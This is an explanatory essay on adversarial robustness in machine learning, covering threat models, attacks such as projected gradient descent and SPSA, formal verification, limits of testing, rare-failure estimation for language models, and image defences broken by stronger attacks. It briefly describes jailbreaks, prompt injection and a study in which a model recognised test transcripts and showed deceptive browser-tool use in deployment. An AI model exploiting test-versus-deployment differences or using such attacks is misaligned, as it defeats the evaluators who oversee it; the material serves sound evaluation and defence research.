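# Verified and apparent robustness in machine learning, and what testing before release can guarantee

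## What it means for a model to be robust, and how anyone could know

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct or permitted outputs when somebody chooses inputs to make it fail. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does well on a large collection of examples. Nobody writes down the rules an image classifier uses to tell a cat from a dog, so developers cannot check the classifier by reading its rules. Instead, they run the model on examples that were not used in training and count the errors.

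A model's score on test examples predicts fairly well how it will do on more examples of the same sort, but not how it will do on examples chosen by an attacker. Spam filters and malware detectors have had attackers from the start, and chatbots have them now. Companies therefore attack their own models before release and report it as good news when the attacks fail. The attacks may have failed because the model has no weakness of that kind, or only because nobody has found one yet.

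### Adversarial examples

The usual illustration comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change to each that would produce a label they had chosen. AlexNet labelled every altered picture in one randomly drawn set "ostrich". The average change over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), less than two of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. A person can hardly tell the original and altered versions apart.

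Random changes do much less harm than adversarial ones. Szegedy and colleagues tested both on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, but the network still classified 51 per cent of them correctly. The paper describes adversarial examples as "pockets" in the space of images, which random sampling around a given image rarely hits. A tester who tries only random noise could therefore wrongly conclude that the network is robust.

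Szegedy and colleagues fooled every network they studied in the same way, on every sample they tried. A much later paper, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), reached the conclusion in its title about the family of image classifiers to which AlexNet belongs. Classifiers that aren't neural networks can be fooled too. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) altered a handwritten "3" until a much simpler classifier took it for a "7". They also found that adding five to ten keywords to a malicious PDF file was almost always enough to get it past a linear detector, which adds up weighted keyword counts.

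Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term "adversarial example" while co-writing the Szegedy paper, notes that the field never settled on a standard definition. One definition that works for both chatbots and photographs is an input, chosen by an attacker within stated limits, that makes a model give a wrong or forbidden output. Without the limits, the definition would be meaningless, because an attacker allowed to replace a picture of a panda with one of a bus can always change the label.

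### The threat model

A threat model defines the limits on the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, much as Biggio and colleagues had done earlier.

An attacker may want the model to give any wrong label, or one particular wrong label. Someone attacking a malware detector usually wants to pass off a malicious file as harmless, and would gain little from getting a harmless file flagged as malicious.

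For images, the attacker's capability is usually defined by a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make as measured by some norm. Chen and Liu (2022), in *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, list the common norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, ℓ2 is the straight-line distance between the two images, ℓ1 is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, and ℓ0 is the number of pixels changed. A claim of robustness "at ε = 0.1 in ℓ∞" therefore covers attacks that change every pixel, each by up to a tenth of the range from black to white. Other kinds of input need other limits. For PDFs, Biggio and colleagues let the attacker add keywords but not remove them, because removal tends to corrupt the file.

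An attacker can often give a language model any text they like. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets the model to do something its safeguards should prevent. A prompt injection makes the model act against its user's intent through instructions hidden in material it processes, such as a web page or an email.

An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Those outputs may include a confidence score for every possible label or only the top label. A black-box attacker can also build a stand-in model, find adversarial examples for it, and try them on the real target. Szegedy and colleagues had already noticed that a fair share of adversarial examples carry over from one network to another.

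Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows everything about how the defence works. They take this from Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, under which a system may rely on a secret key, which its owner can replace after a leak, but should not rely on a secret design. A model that is robust to this white-box attacker is also robust to a black-box attacker, who knows less, but the reverse does not follow.

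A threat model should also specify how much computation an attacker may use, but such a limit is hard to justify. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a model is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one, because the examples exist either way. Cryptographers do rely on computational limits, but they have mathematical grounds for thinking that certain problems are beyond their standard attacker's reach. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) drew this comparison and conceded that machine learning had no comparable understanding of how hard its own problems are. A defence that only increases the computation needed for an attack may still be worth having, but its owner should state how much is needed.

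Carlini and colleagues point out that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. The threat model also limits which attacks can refute the claim. If researchers claim that a defence withstands changes of ℓ2 size up to 1.5, an attack of a different kind may be informative, but it does not refute their claim.

### True, verified and apparent robustness

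Under a fixed threat model, a model has true robustness if no input within the limits makes it fail, whether or not anyone can show it. It has verified robustness if someone has established this by a proof or a sound bound, for a stated property and a stated set of inputs. It has apparent robustness if no attack tried so far has succeeded.

If the proof is correct, a verified model is truly robust, and a truly robust model will always appear robust when tested. Neither implication holds in reverse. A model may be robust even though every available method of proof is too weak or too slow to show it, and a model that has withstood a hundred attacks may still fail against the next one.

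Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", because a defender has to show that no attack works. Without a proof, the only evidence is that people tried to break the defence and failed, and the strength of that evidence depends on how hard they tried. Surviving off-the-shelf attacks is weak evidence, since their makers tuned them against older defences. Surviving an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces, is stronger evidence.

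### What an attack measures

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put the gap between apparent and true robustness into a formula. Let m_θ be a model with weights θ, and let ℓ be a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. For a classifier the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Ordinary testing estimates the average loss over inputs x, with correct labels y, drawn from some distribution. The adversarial risk puts a worst case inside that average:

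L(θ) = E [ sup { ℓ(m_θ(x′), y) : x′ ∈ N_ε(x) } ]

Here N_ε(x) is the allowed neighbourhood, the set of inputs within distance ε of x. The supremum, sup, is in effect the worst loss an attacker could cause in that neighbourhood, and E averages over inputs and labels. With the 0-or-1 loss, L(θ) is the share of inputs that have at least one adversarial example within distance ε.

Computing the supremum is usually out of reach, so evaluators run an attack. An attack f is a procedure that takes the model, an input and its label, and returns one point in the neighbourhood. The loss at those points gives the surrogate risk:

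L̂(θ, f) = E [ ℓ(m_θ(f(θ, x, y)), y) ]

Uesato and colleagues call the difference between the two the model's obscurity to that attack:

Obscurity(θ, f) = L(θ) − L̂(θ, f)

The attack returns a single member of the neighbourhood, and the loss there cannot exceed the worst loss over the whole neighbourhood. That holds for every input, so it holds on average. The surrogate risk L̂ is therefore a lower bound on the true risk L, whatever the attack. A low L̂ can come from a strong model or a weak attack, and we cannot tell which from L̂ alone.

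Ordinary test error, by contrast, is as likely to come out a little high as a little low, and a larger test set makes it more accurate. A larger test set does not reduce obscurity, because the same attack will keep missing the same weaknesses, but a better attack can. If a second attack reaches a higher surrogate risk than the first, the difference is a lower bound on the model's obscurity to the first. Uesato and colleagues used this comparison to show that several published defences had mostly made adversarial examples harder to find.

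The attack that many evaluations of image classifiers start from is projected gradient descent, and it needs white-box access. The attacker begins with an image and computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each pixel, whether brightening it slightly would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The attacker then shifts every pixel by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss. If a pixel has strayed further than ε from its original value, the attacker moves it back to the edge of the permitted range, and this is the "projection". Then the attacker computes a fresh gradient at the new image and repeats. In symbols, one step is x_next = Π(x + α · sign(∇ℓ)), where ∇ℓ is the gradient and Π the projection. With a budget of 8 levels, a pixel that started at 120 can finish anywhere from 112 to 128. (The procedure climbs the loss. "Descent" is in the name because climbing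 a quantity is the same as descending its negative.)

An attack that follows the gradient to increase the loss stops at a nearby local maximum, which may not be the highest. Mądry and colleagues investigated this by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The attacks ended at very similar losses, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist that their restarts had not reached.

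An attack can also fail for the simpler reason that the model's output hardly changes from one input to the next, which leaves the gradient close to zero. In the PDF experiments of 2013, neural networks withstood the basic gradient attack far better than linear detectors did. Biggio and colleagues traced this to such flat regions, where the search stopped after a few steps. When they added a term that drew the search towards known harmless files, it continued, and the networks let many more malicious files through. Those files had been within the attacker's limits all along, but the basic attack had failed to find them. Uesato and colleagues named this problem obscurity five years later.

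Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, find two more ways a measurement can overstate a model's robustness. The first comes from the loss. The 0-or-1 loss has no slope for an attack to follow, so the attack uses a smooth loss instead, and the model may still assign the correct label at the point where that loss peaks. The second comes from the neighbourhood. People care about the set of images that look the same to a human, but nobody can write that set down, so the ε-ball is used as a stand-in. A proof can remove the errors that come from the loss and from the search, but it still covers only the neighbourhood specified in the threat model.

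### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator has 100 test images, a threat model, an attack and a verifier. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that the model's label cannot change anywhere in the neighbourhood of an image, and a successful proof is called a certificate. The verifier is sound if it never certifies an image whose label can change within that neighbourhood. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case.

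The attack breaks 53 of the images, including any that the model got wrong to begin with, since the attacker may leave an image unchanged. The verifier proves 30 images safe. The attack did not break the remaining 17, but the verifier did not prove them safe either.

True robust accuracy on these images therefore lies between 30 and 47 per cent. A developer who ran only the attack would report 47 per cent, and many readers would take that figure for the model's robustness, although it is only an upper bound. In the terms of Uesato and colleagues, the surrogate risk is 0.53, the true adversarial risk is between 0.53 and 0.70, and the obscurity is between 0 and 0.17. Better attacks can lower the upper bound on accuracy and better verifiers can raise the lower bound, but the two can never cross. If an attack breaks a certified image, either the verifier is unsound or the code has a bug.

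The size of this gap varies a great deal between evaluations. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports an MNIST network with an ordinary error rate of 4.2 per cent and a certificate that no attack at ε = 0.1 could push the error above 35 per cent. On those figures alone, the true error rate under attack could be anywhere between the two. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake closed the gap for another MNIST classifier at the same ε in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017). They found an adversarial example for 4.38 per cent of the images and certified that none existed for the rest. Across the networks they studied, their verifier found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient attack did, so testing with the attack alone would have made those networks look more robust than they were.

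### Too many inputs to try

Trying every possible input would settle the 17 undecided images if the space of inputs were small enough, and it would count as a proof. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on the limits of software testing, explains that if a function accepts only a finite set of inputs, running it on all of them proves it correct. The digital versions of an image are also finite in number.

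No computer will ever be able to test every possible input one by one, because there are too many. If an attacker can change each of an image's 784 pixels by at most one level, each pixel can go down, stay the same or go up, which gives 3^784, or about 10^374, possible images. Fully black pixels can't go down, but even if every pixel were black, there would still be 2^784, or about 10^236. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20, or 10^100, possible texts of only 20 tokens.

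The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same calculation for a much smaller object. In his lecture *On the reliability of programs* he considered the multiplication circuit of his university's computer, which multiplied two 27-bit numbers. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, and trying them all at 2^14 a second would take some 30,000 years. He also concluded that the machine would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its whole working life, so any sample of tests would be a negligible fraction too and could miss whole classes of critical cases.

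Dijkstra's best-known sentence on testing, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs," comes from an exchange at a NATO conference in Rome in October 1969. The conference report is *Software Engineering Techniques*, edited by Buxton and Randell (1970). Alan Perlis had just argued that much of a program's complexity is spurious, and that a number of test cases, if properly studied, would exhaust the problem. The two positions are closer than they sound, because knowing that a handful of cases is enough requires a proof that the rest follow from them. Dijkstra spelled this out in *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970). As long as people treat a mechanism as a black box, they can only test it. Once they look at its internal structure, they can reason that if certain cases work, all the others must.

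### Proofs about whole sets of inputs

The counting argument rules out reaching certainty by testing every input, but a proof can still provide it, because a proof covers a whole set of inputs at once. The size of the set may hardly matter. Discussions of AI testing often stop at the counting argument and leave out this possibility.

A very simple classifier shows how. Suppose it tells "3" from "7" by multiplying each pixel by a weight, adding up the results, and answering "3" if the total is above zero. A certain image scores 50, and the absolute values of the 784 weights add up to 40. An attacker who may shift each pixel by one level does the most damage by shifting every pixel in the direction that lowers the score. This lowers it by 40, to 10, which is still above zero. One sum of 784 terms therefore proves that the answer is "3" for all 3^784 images and for all the fractional values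 in between.

A neural network stacks many sums of this kind in layers, with a simple non-linear step between them, most commonly the ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. A verifier can start from the range of each pixel and work out the range of every sum, layer by layer. If a unit's range lies entirely above zero, its ReLU changes nothing, and if the range lies entirely below, the output is always zero. The verifier needs to consider separate cases only for units whose range straddles zero. These cases can multiply quickly, and exact verification is computationally hard in general, but the difficulty depends on the number of straddling units rather than the number of images.

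Tjeng and colleagues could verify networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs because the inputs to a large share of the ReLUs in their networks stayed on one side of zero. In one series of MNIST runs at ε = 0.1, their verifier averaged 3.5 seconds per image on an eight-processor machine with 8 gigabytes of memory, and for at least half of the images it had no branches to explore. At this ε, each pixel can move 25 levels either way, so the neighbourhood of a single image may hold around 10^1,339 images.

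Faster verifiers give up completeness. They replace the exact set of outputs an attacker could reach with a larger set of simpler shape that contains it. If the whole larger set is safe, so is the exact set. If part of the larger set is unsafe, the result is inconclusive, because the network may be unable to produce any of the unsafe outputs. This is one way a robust image can end up among the 17.

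Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, applied Dijkstra's remark to machine learning. They wrote that finding n failures in testing shows that at least n inputs fail, whereas a security guarantee must show that at most n do. They concluded that practitioners should verify their models but, at the time, knew only how to test them. They also saw two limits in the existing proofs. The proofs cover only the neighbourhoods of images that somebody already has, and nobody can list all the images a deployed system will receive. The neighbourhoods are also small and somewhat arbitrary, while the region in which the label should stay the same is presumably larger and less regular.

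Verifiers have improved a good deal since then, and researchers now enter them in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, scores nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce the input that causes it. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

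They also note that many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact arithmetic, while the computers that run the networks round their numbers. Earlier editions of the contest tolerated small numerical discrepancies, so in principle a proof and a counterexample for the same task could both count as correct. The 2026 rules are stricter, but whether a counterexample very close to the boundary is valid may still depend on the software that runs the network. A certificate therefore holds for the network as the verifier models it, which differs very slightly from the network people use.

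Apart from the problems of size and rounding, a proof needs a precisely defined property. The verifier of Tjeng and colleagues requires one that can be written as linear inequalities on the network's outputs, over a set of inputs with flat sides. "The score for 3 stays above the score for every other digit" is easy to write this way. "The reply gives no useful help to a poisoner" has no obvious translation into inequalities, and the inputs to cover are whatever a user may type. Before anyone could try to prove such a property of a chatbot for all 10^100 possible texts, they would have to define it mathematically.

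## Random tests that find no failures

Until someone can define a harmful reply mathematically, chatbot developers have to rely on tests. Suppose a test goes as well as possible. The developer draws 10,000 queries at random from the kind that users will send, and a reliable grader reads every reply and finds no failures.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the model fails on a random query. If the trials are independent, n of them all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this probability has fallen to 5 per cent:

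(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a test on n independent random inputs finds no failures, the rule of three gives 3/n as an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence. If the rate were above 3/n, more than 95 per cent of such tests would find at least one failure. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but a test of this size can't show that.

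After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03 per cent. A service that answers 100 million queries a day could still fail 30,000 times a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million trials without a failure, which is three days of the service's traffic.

Small random tests often miss rare failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a direct count of eight failures in 100,000 outputs from one fine-tuned model. A tester who drew 512 of that model's outputs, the size of many of the paper's smaller batches, would see no failures 96 per cent of the time.

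The bound also assumes that real use resembles the test, and some models can distinguish the two. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts of its own work came from tests. It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of those from conventional tests as tests, against 5.38 per cent of those from real use. Their remedy is to take real conversations with an earlier model, cut them off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. Forecasts made this way were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a certain deceptive use of the browser tool, while the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high.

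### Failure rates too low to measure

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, shows how long it takes to test for very low failure rates. Life-critical systems typically had to have a failure probability of about 10^−7 to 10^−9 for a mission of one to ten hours. At 10^−9 for ten hours, the average time to a failure is about 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take 114 years on average. By the rule of three, establishing the rate with 95 per cent confidence requires a failure-free test three times as long.

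Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear, record how fast the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In one program they studied, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.0008 over six stages of debugging. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second needs a failure probability of about 3 × 10^−15 per input. If the trend continued to that level, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

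The other shortcut is redundancy. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, each version fails on one input in a million, and the system follows the majority. If the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together on only about 3 inputs in 10^12. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. Showing that the versions are independent enough takes about as much testing as showing that the whole system is reliable. The same goes for a chatbot behind a safety classifier, a separate model that screens its inputs or outputs. Multiplying their failure rates gives a small number, but that number is accurate only if the two fail independently.

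The one exception is a system that runs rarely in use but that testers can run quickly, which makes testing feasible. If the system receives one input a month in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure in testing drops to 16 days. The opposite is true of a popular chatbot, whose users run it far more often than its testers can.

Testing cannot establish reliability at this level, though the software may still be reliable. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

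### An attacker does not sample at random

The failures considered so far have been accidental. The rule of three puts an upper bound on how often random queries fail, but an attacker needs only one failing query and can send it repeatedly. If one query in a trillion fails, random testing will almost certainly miss it. The bound will still be correct, but it doesn't limit the adversarial risk, which depends on the worst input the attacker can reach.

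Adding random noise to a given image hardly helps to find failures either, as Szegedy and colleagues found with handwritten digits. One reason is the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Suppose the boundary between the right label and a wrong one is flat near this point and ε/10 away. An attacker who knows the direction to the boundary can cross it with a tenth of the allowed perturbation ε.

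The tester takes a step of the full length ε in a random direction. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of the step's 3,072 components add up to ε², so a typical component is ε/√3072, or about ε/55. To cross the boundary, the component pointing towards it must exceed ε/10, which is 5.5 times the typical size. The component follows a bell curve very closely, so the probability of a value that large is about 1.4 × 10^−8, or one in 70 million. In three dimensions, the same step would cross the boundary 45 per cent of the time.

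A tester would therefore need more than 200 million random steps for a 95 per cent chance of crossing the boundary even once. Yet the wrong label applies everywhere beyond the boundary, which is half of the space. Random tests can miss adversarial examples even when those examples aren't confined to small, isolated pockets.

### Accurate, apparently stable and vulnerable

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved a set of theorems about this geometry. Their simplest model has two classes of points in n dimensions, each filling a ball of radius 1. The centres are 2s apart, and the classifier splits the space with a flat boundary halfway between them. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any flat slice through its centre. Almost every point is therefore on the correct side of the boundary,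 at a distance of roughly s, even when s is small and the balls overlap almost completely.

If the points are evenly spread and δ is the size of the change, with δ between s and 1 + s, then:

- the share of points with the correct label is at least 1 − ½(1 − s²)^(n/2);
- the share that an attacker can push to a wrong label is at least 1 − ½(1 − (δ − s)²)^(n/2);
- the probability that a random point has a wrong label after a random change is at most (1 − (s/(1 + δ))²)^(n/2).

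With n = 10,000, s = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the classifier is right on more than 99.999 per cent of points, and an attacker can change the label of more than 99.999 per cent of them. After a random change no larger than the attacker's, the label is wrong at most about 3 times in 100,000. Sutton and colleagues also proved that an attacker who follows the gradient moves in exactly the right direction.

When points cluster, each of the small terms in the theorems grows by a factor of A^n, where A is 1 for evenly spread points and larger for more tightly clustered ones. With the numbers above, the theorems no longer guarantee anything about random changes once A exceeds about 1.001. Real photographs do not fill a ball evenly, so the theorems explain how the three properties can coexist but do not prove that they do in any real network.

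Sutton and colleagues trained 45 networks, each to distinguish one pair of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. The networks labelled 94 per cent of test images correctly on average. A simple gradient attack then made them mislabel between 70 and almost 100 per cent of those correctly labelled images, depending on the pair. For each image on which the attack succeeded, the researchers tried 2,000 random changes of about the same size as the smallest successful attack. These random changes caused errors on at most 0.3 per cent of the test images for any pair, counting an image as an error if even one of the 2,000 changed its label.

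Random changes ten times as large changed the label of between 5 and 59 per cent of the images, usually in only a few of the 2,000 attempts. The label changed 83 times for one picture of a cat and 4 times for one of an aeroplane. If the boundary were flat and at the distance of the successful attack, random changes would have changed the label of only about one image in 36,000. The real boundaries must therefore be curved, or closer than the simple attack could find. Enough random noise reveals something about a network, but it also makes the picture hard for a person to make out.

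Training the networks on noisy images did not remove the weakness. Sutton and colleagues report results for nine of the pairs. With the strongest noise, accuracy on test images fell in all nine, by 5 to 21 percentage points, and the share of correctly labelled images open to attack rose in five. (Noise can yield a certificate when a theorem connects a classifier's average behaviour under noise to its worst case, as a later section explains.)

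### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Some researchers try to estimate the probability of a rare failure without waiting for it to happen, usually by importance sampling. Suppose that a model fails whenever a query contains a certain word, and that one query in a million contains it. A tester can write queries of which half contain the word, and then count each failure as 2 millionths of a failure, because the word is 500,000 times as common in the test as in real use. The model will fail on about 5,000 of 10,000 such queries, and the weighted average will be about one in a million, the true failure rate. In general, if p(x) is the probability of an input in real use and q(x) is its probability in the test, the tester weights each failure by p(x)/q(x).

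Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared four methods of estimating such probabilities on small language models of one to four layers. A model counted as failing when it chose a particular token as its next output, which happened for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion (2^32) inputs. Each method was given only 65,536 (2^16) inputs.

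The two methods that used importance sampling, with gradients guiding the search for inputs that trigger the token, did best. But they have to find such inputs, which is sometimes infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that leads to a chosen output is infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

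A third method avoids the search. It splits the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes just before choosing a token, into two parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, as if they were independent, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method did worse than importance sampling but better than the fourth method, a simple bell-curve fit.

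Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that Wu and Hilton scored the methods after adjusting the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer facing a real rare failure would not know. They also report that for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often returns an estimate of zero, while the pairing method tends to overestimate. Their alternative breaks one very unlikely event into a chain of likelier ones. For example, nine steps that each succeed one time in ten give a probability of one in a billion. This method was often more accurate, but they too tested only small models.

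On larger models, importance sampling works well where failures cluster and are easy to recognise. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrated its sampling on the versions of school mathematics problems that models most often get wrong. It measured error rates of 0.1 to 0.01 per cent with a standard error of about 1 per cent of the rate. Models that all scored above 99.9 per cent had failure rates that differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

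Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead extrapolate from a small set of queries to a much larger one. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so each query has an "elicitation probability", the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This can be above zero even if no reply has shown the behaviour. The researchers measured it for 100 to 1,000 queries and converted each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line at high scores. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores and extended it to estimate the highest elicitation probability in the larger set.

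For misuse, forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth 86 per cent of the time. These forecasts are rough, but more informative than a report of no failures. Most of them estimated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation, rather than the probability of any reply that would help an attacker.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability that a language model will give a harmful reply to a given query. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6 per cent of the requests got a harmful reply. When the researchers sampled 10,000 random replies to each request, 74 per cent of the requests got at least one harmful reply. To reduce the number of samples needed, they altered the model's activations to make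 an unsafe version, sampled from that, and weighted the results as in importance sampling. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights and a judge that recognises harmful replies.

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that if a tester draws n replies per query, the failure counts determine only n summary numbers about how failure probabilities vary between queries, however many queries the tester uses. Any forecast for more than n attempts per query therefore depends on an assumption about the shape of that variation.

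The estimates also depend heavily on how a query is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword each request 25 times without trying to provoke harmful replies. For one request, rewording raised the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would reply harmfully from 5 × 10^−12 to 1.5 × 10^−3. Averaging over many wordings better reflects ordinary use, but an attacker can try all 25 and keep the one that works best. Jones and colleagues assumed that attackers do not adapt in this way, but acknowledged that real attackers may.

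## Image classifiers whose defences fell to better attacks

Even if a defender tests a model against every published attack, an attacker can still design a new one for that defence. Image classifiers have the longest record of this happening. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later studies showed to be ineffective. In many such cases, the original evaluation used an attack that couldn't find existing adversarial examples.

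### How a defence can hide the slope

Projected gradient descent uses the gradient of the model's loss to find adversarial examples. Gradient masking is any effect that makes this gradient useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

The simple classifier from earlier, which adds up weighted pixels and answers "3" if the total is above zero, shows how this can happen. One image scores 50, and the absolute values of the weights add up to 40. An attacker who may change each pixel by two levels can lower the score by 80, to −30, so an adversarial example exists. The slope for each pixel is its weight, so a gradient attack finds the example at once.

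Now suppose the defender rounds the score to the nearest whole number. The rounded score changes only in jumps, and between jumps its gradient is zero. The attack moves each pixel by α times the sign of the gradient, so it leaves the image unchanged, and the evaluator records that it failed. But rounding affects the labels only of images that score between 0 and 0.5. The image that scores −30 still gets the wrong label, and the attacker only needs another way to find it.

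One way is to measure the slope instead of calculating it. Uesato and colleagues did this with a method from the 1990s called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA. The attacker draws a random pattern v that assigns +1 or −1 to every pixel, then runs the model on the image with a small multiple of the pattern added and again with it subtracted. If f is the margin by which the right label leads, the estimated slope for pixel j is

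g_j = [f(x + δv) − f(x − δv)] / (2δ · v_j)

For the simple classifier without rounding, this equals the pixel's weight plus all the other weights, each with a random sign. Over many patterns the other weights cancel out, and the average approaches the true slope. Rounding makes each measurement less accurate but doesn't reduce it to zero if δ is large enough for the score to cross a few jumps. The attacker then moves the image in the direction that lowers the margin, brings it back within the budget ε and repeats. SPSA needs only the model's output scores, but it takes orders of magnitude more computation than a gradient attack.

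### Five defences retested in 2018

Uesato and colleagues tested four defences that they suspected of hiding adversarial examples, along with adversarial training, which they did not suspect of this. For each defence, they first reproduced the kind of attack it had survived, then tried a stronger one. Here ε is measured in pixel levels from 0 to 255, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs.

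| Defence | Images | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 75% | under 10% | SPSA |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, ε = 2 | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, ε = 2 | 36% | about 1% | Gradient averaged over the random choices |
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet, ε = 2 | 75% | 0% | Projected gradient descent on the whole system |
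| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 47% | just under 47% | SPSA, added to projected gradient descent |

The drop in each row is a lower bound on what they call obscurity, the gap between measured and true adversarial risk.

PixelDefend uses a separate generative model to adjust each image before classification, making it more typical of the training data. The adjustment takes many steps, and a gradient calculated back through all of them shrinks to almost nothing. The SPSA attack avoids this problem because it only compares outputs. Running it against PixelDefend took a lot of computation, and Uesato and colleagues suspected that even more would reveal further adversarial examples.

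The guided denoiser is a neural network that cleans up an image before it reaches the classifier. It won a 2017 competition against more than 100 attacks whose makers did not know which defence they faced. Its "white-box" evaluation used adversarial examples made for the classifier without the denoiser. The denoiser did not mask gradients, so Uesato and colleagues could treat it and the classifier as one network and run an ordinary gradient attack, which reduced accuracy from 75 per cent to zero.

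They also tested PixelDefend's generative model as a detector that rejects untypical images. It caught 99.7 per cent of the adversarial examples from an attack that did not account for it, while wrongly rejecting 1 per cent of ordinary images. They then changed the attack to search for images that were both misclassified and typical. The detector caught none of these, and they scored as more typical than the original photographs.

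### The defences accepted at ICLR 2018

Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner reached similar conclusions at about the same time. In a talk on *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, they counted thirteen defence papers at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Nine claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of those relied on masked gradients, and the three researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, within each paper's own threat model.

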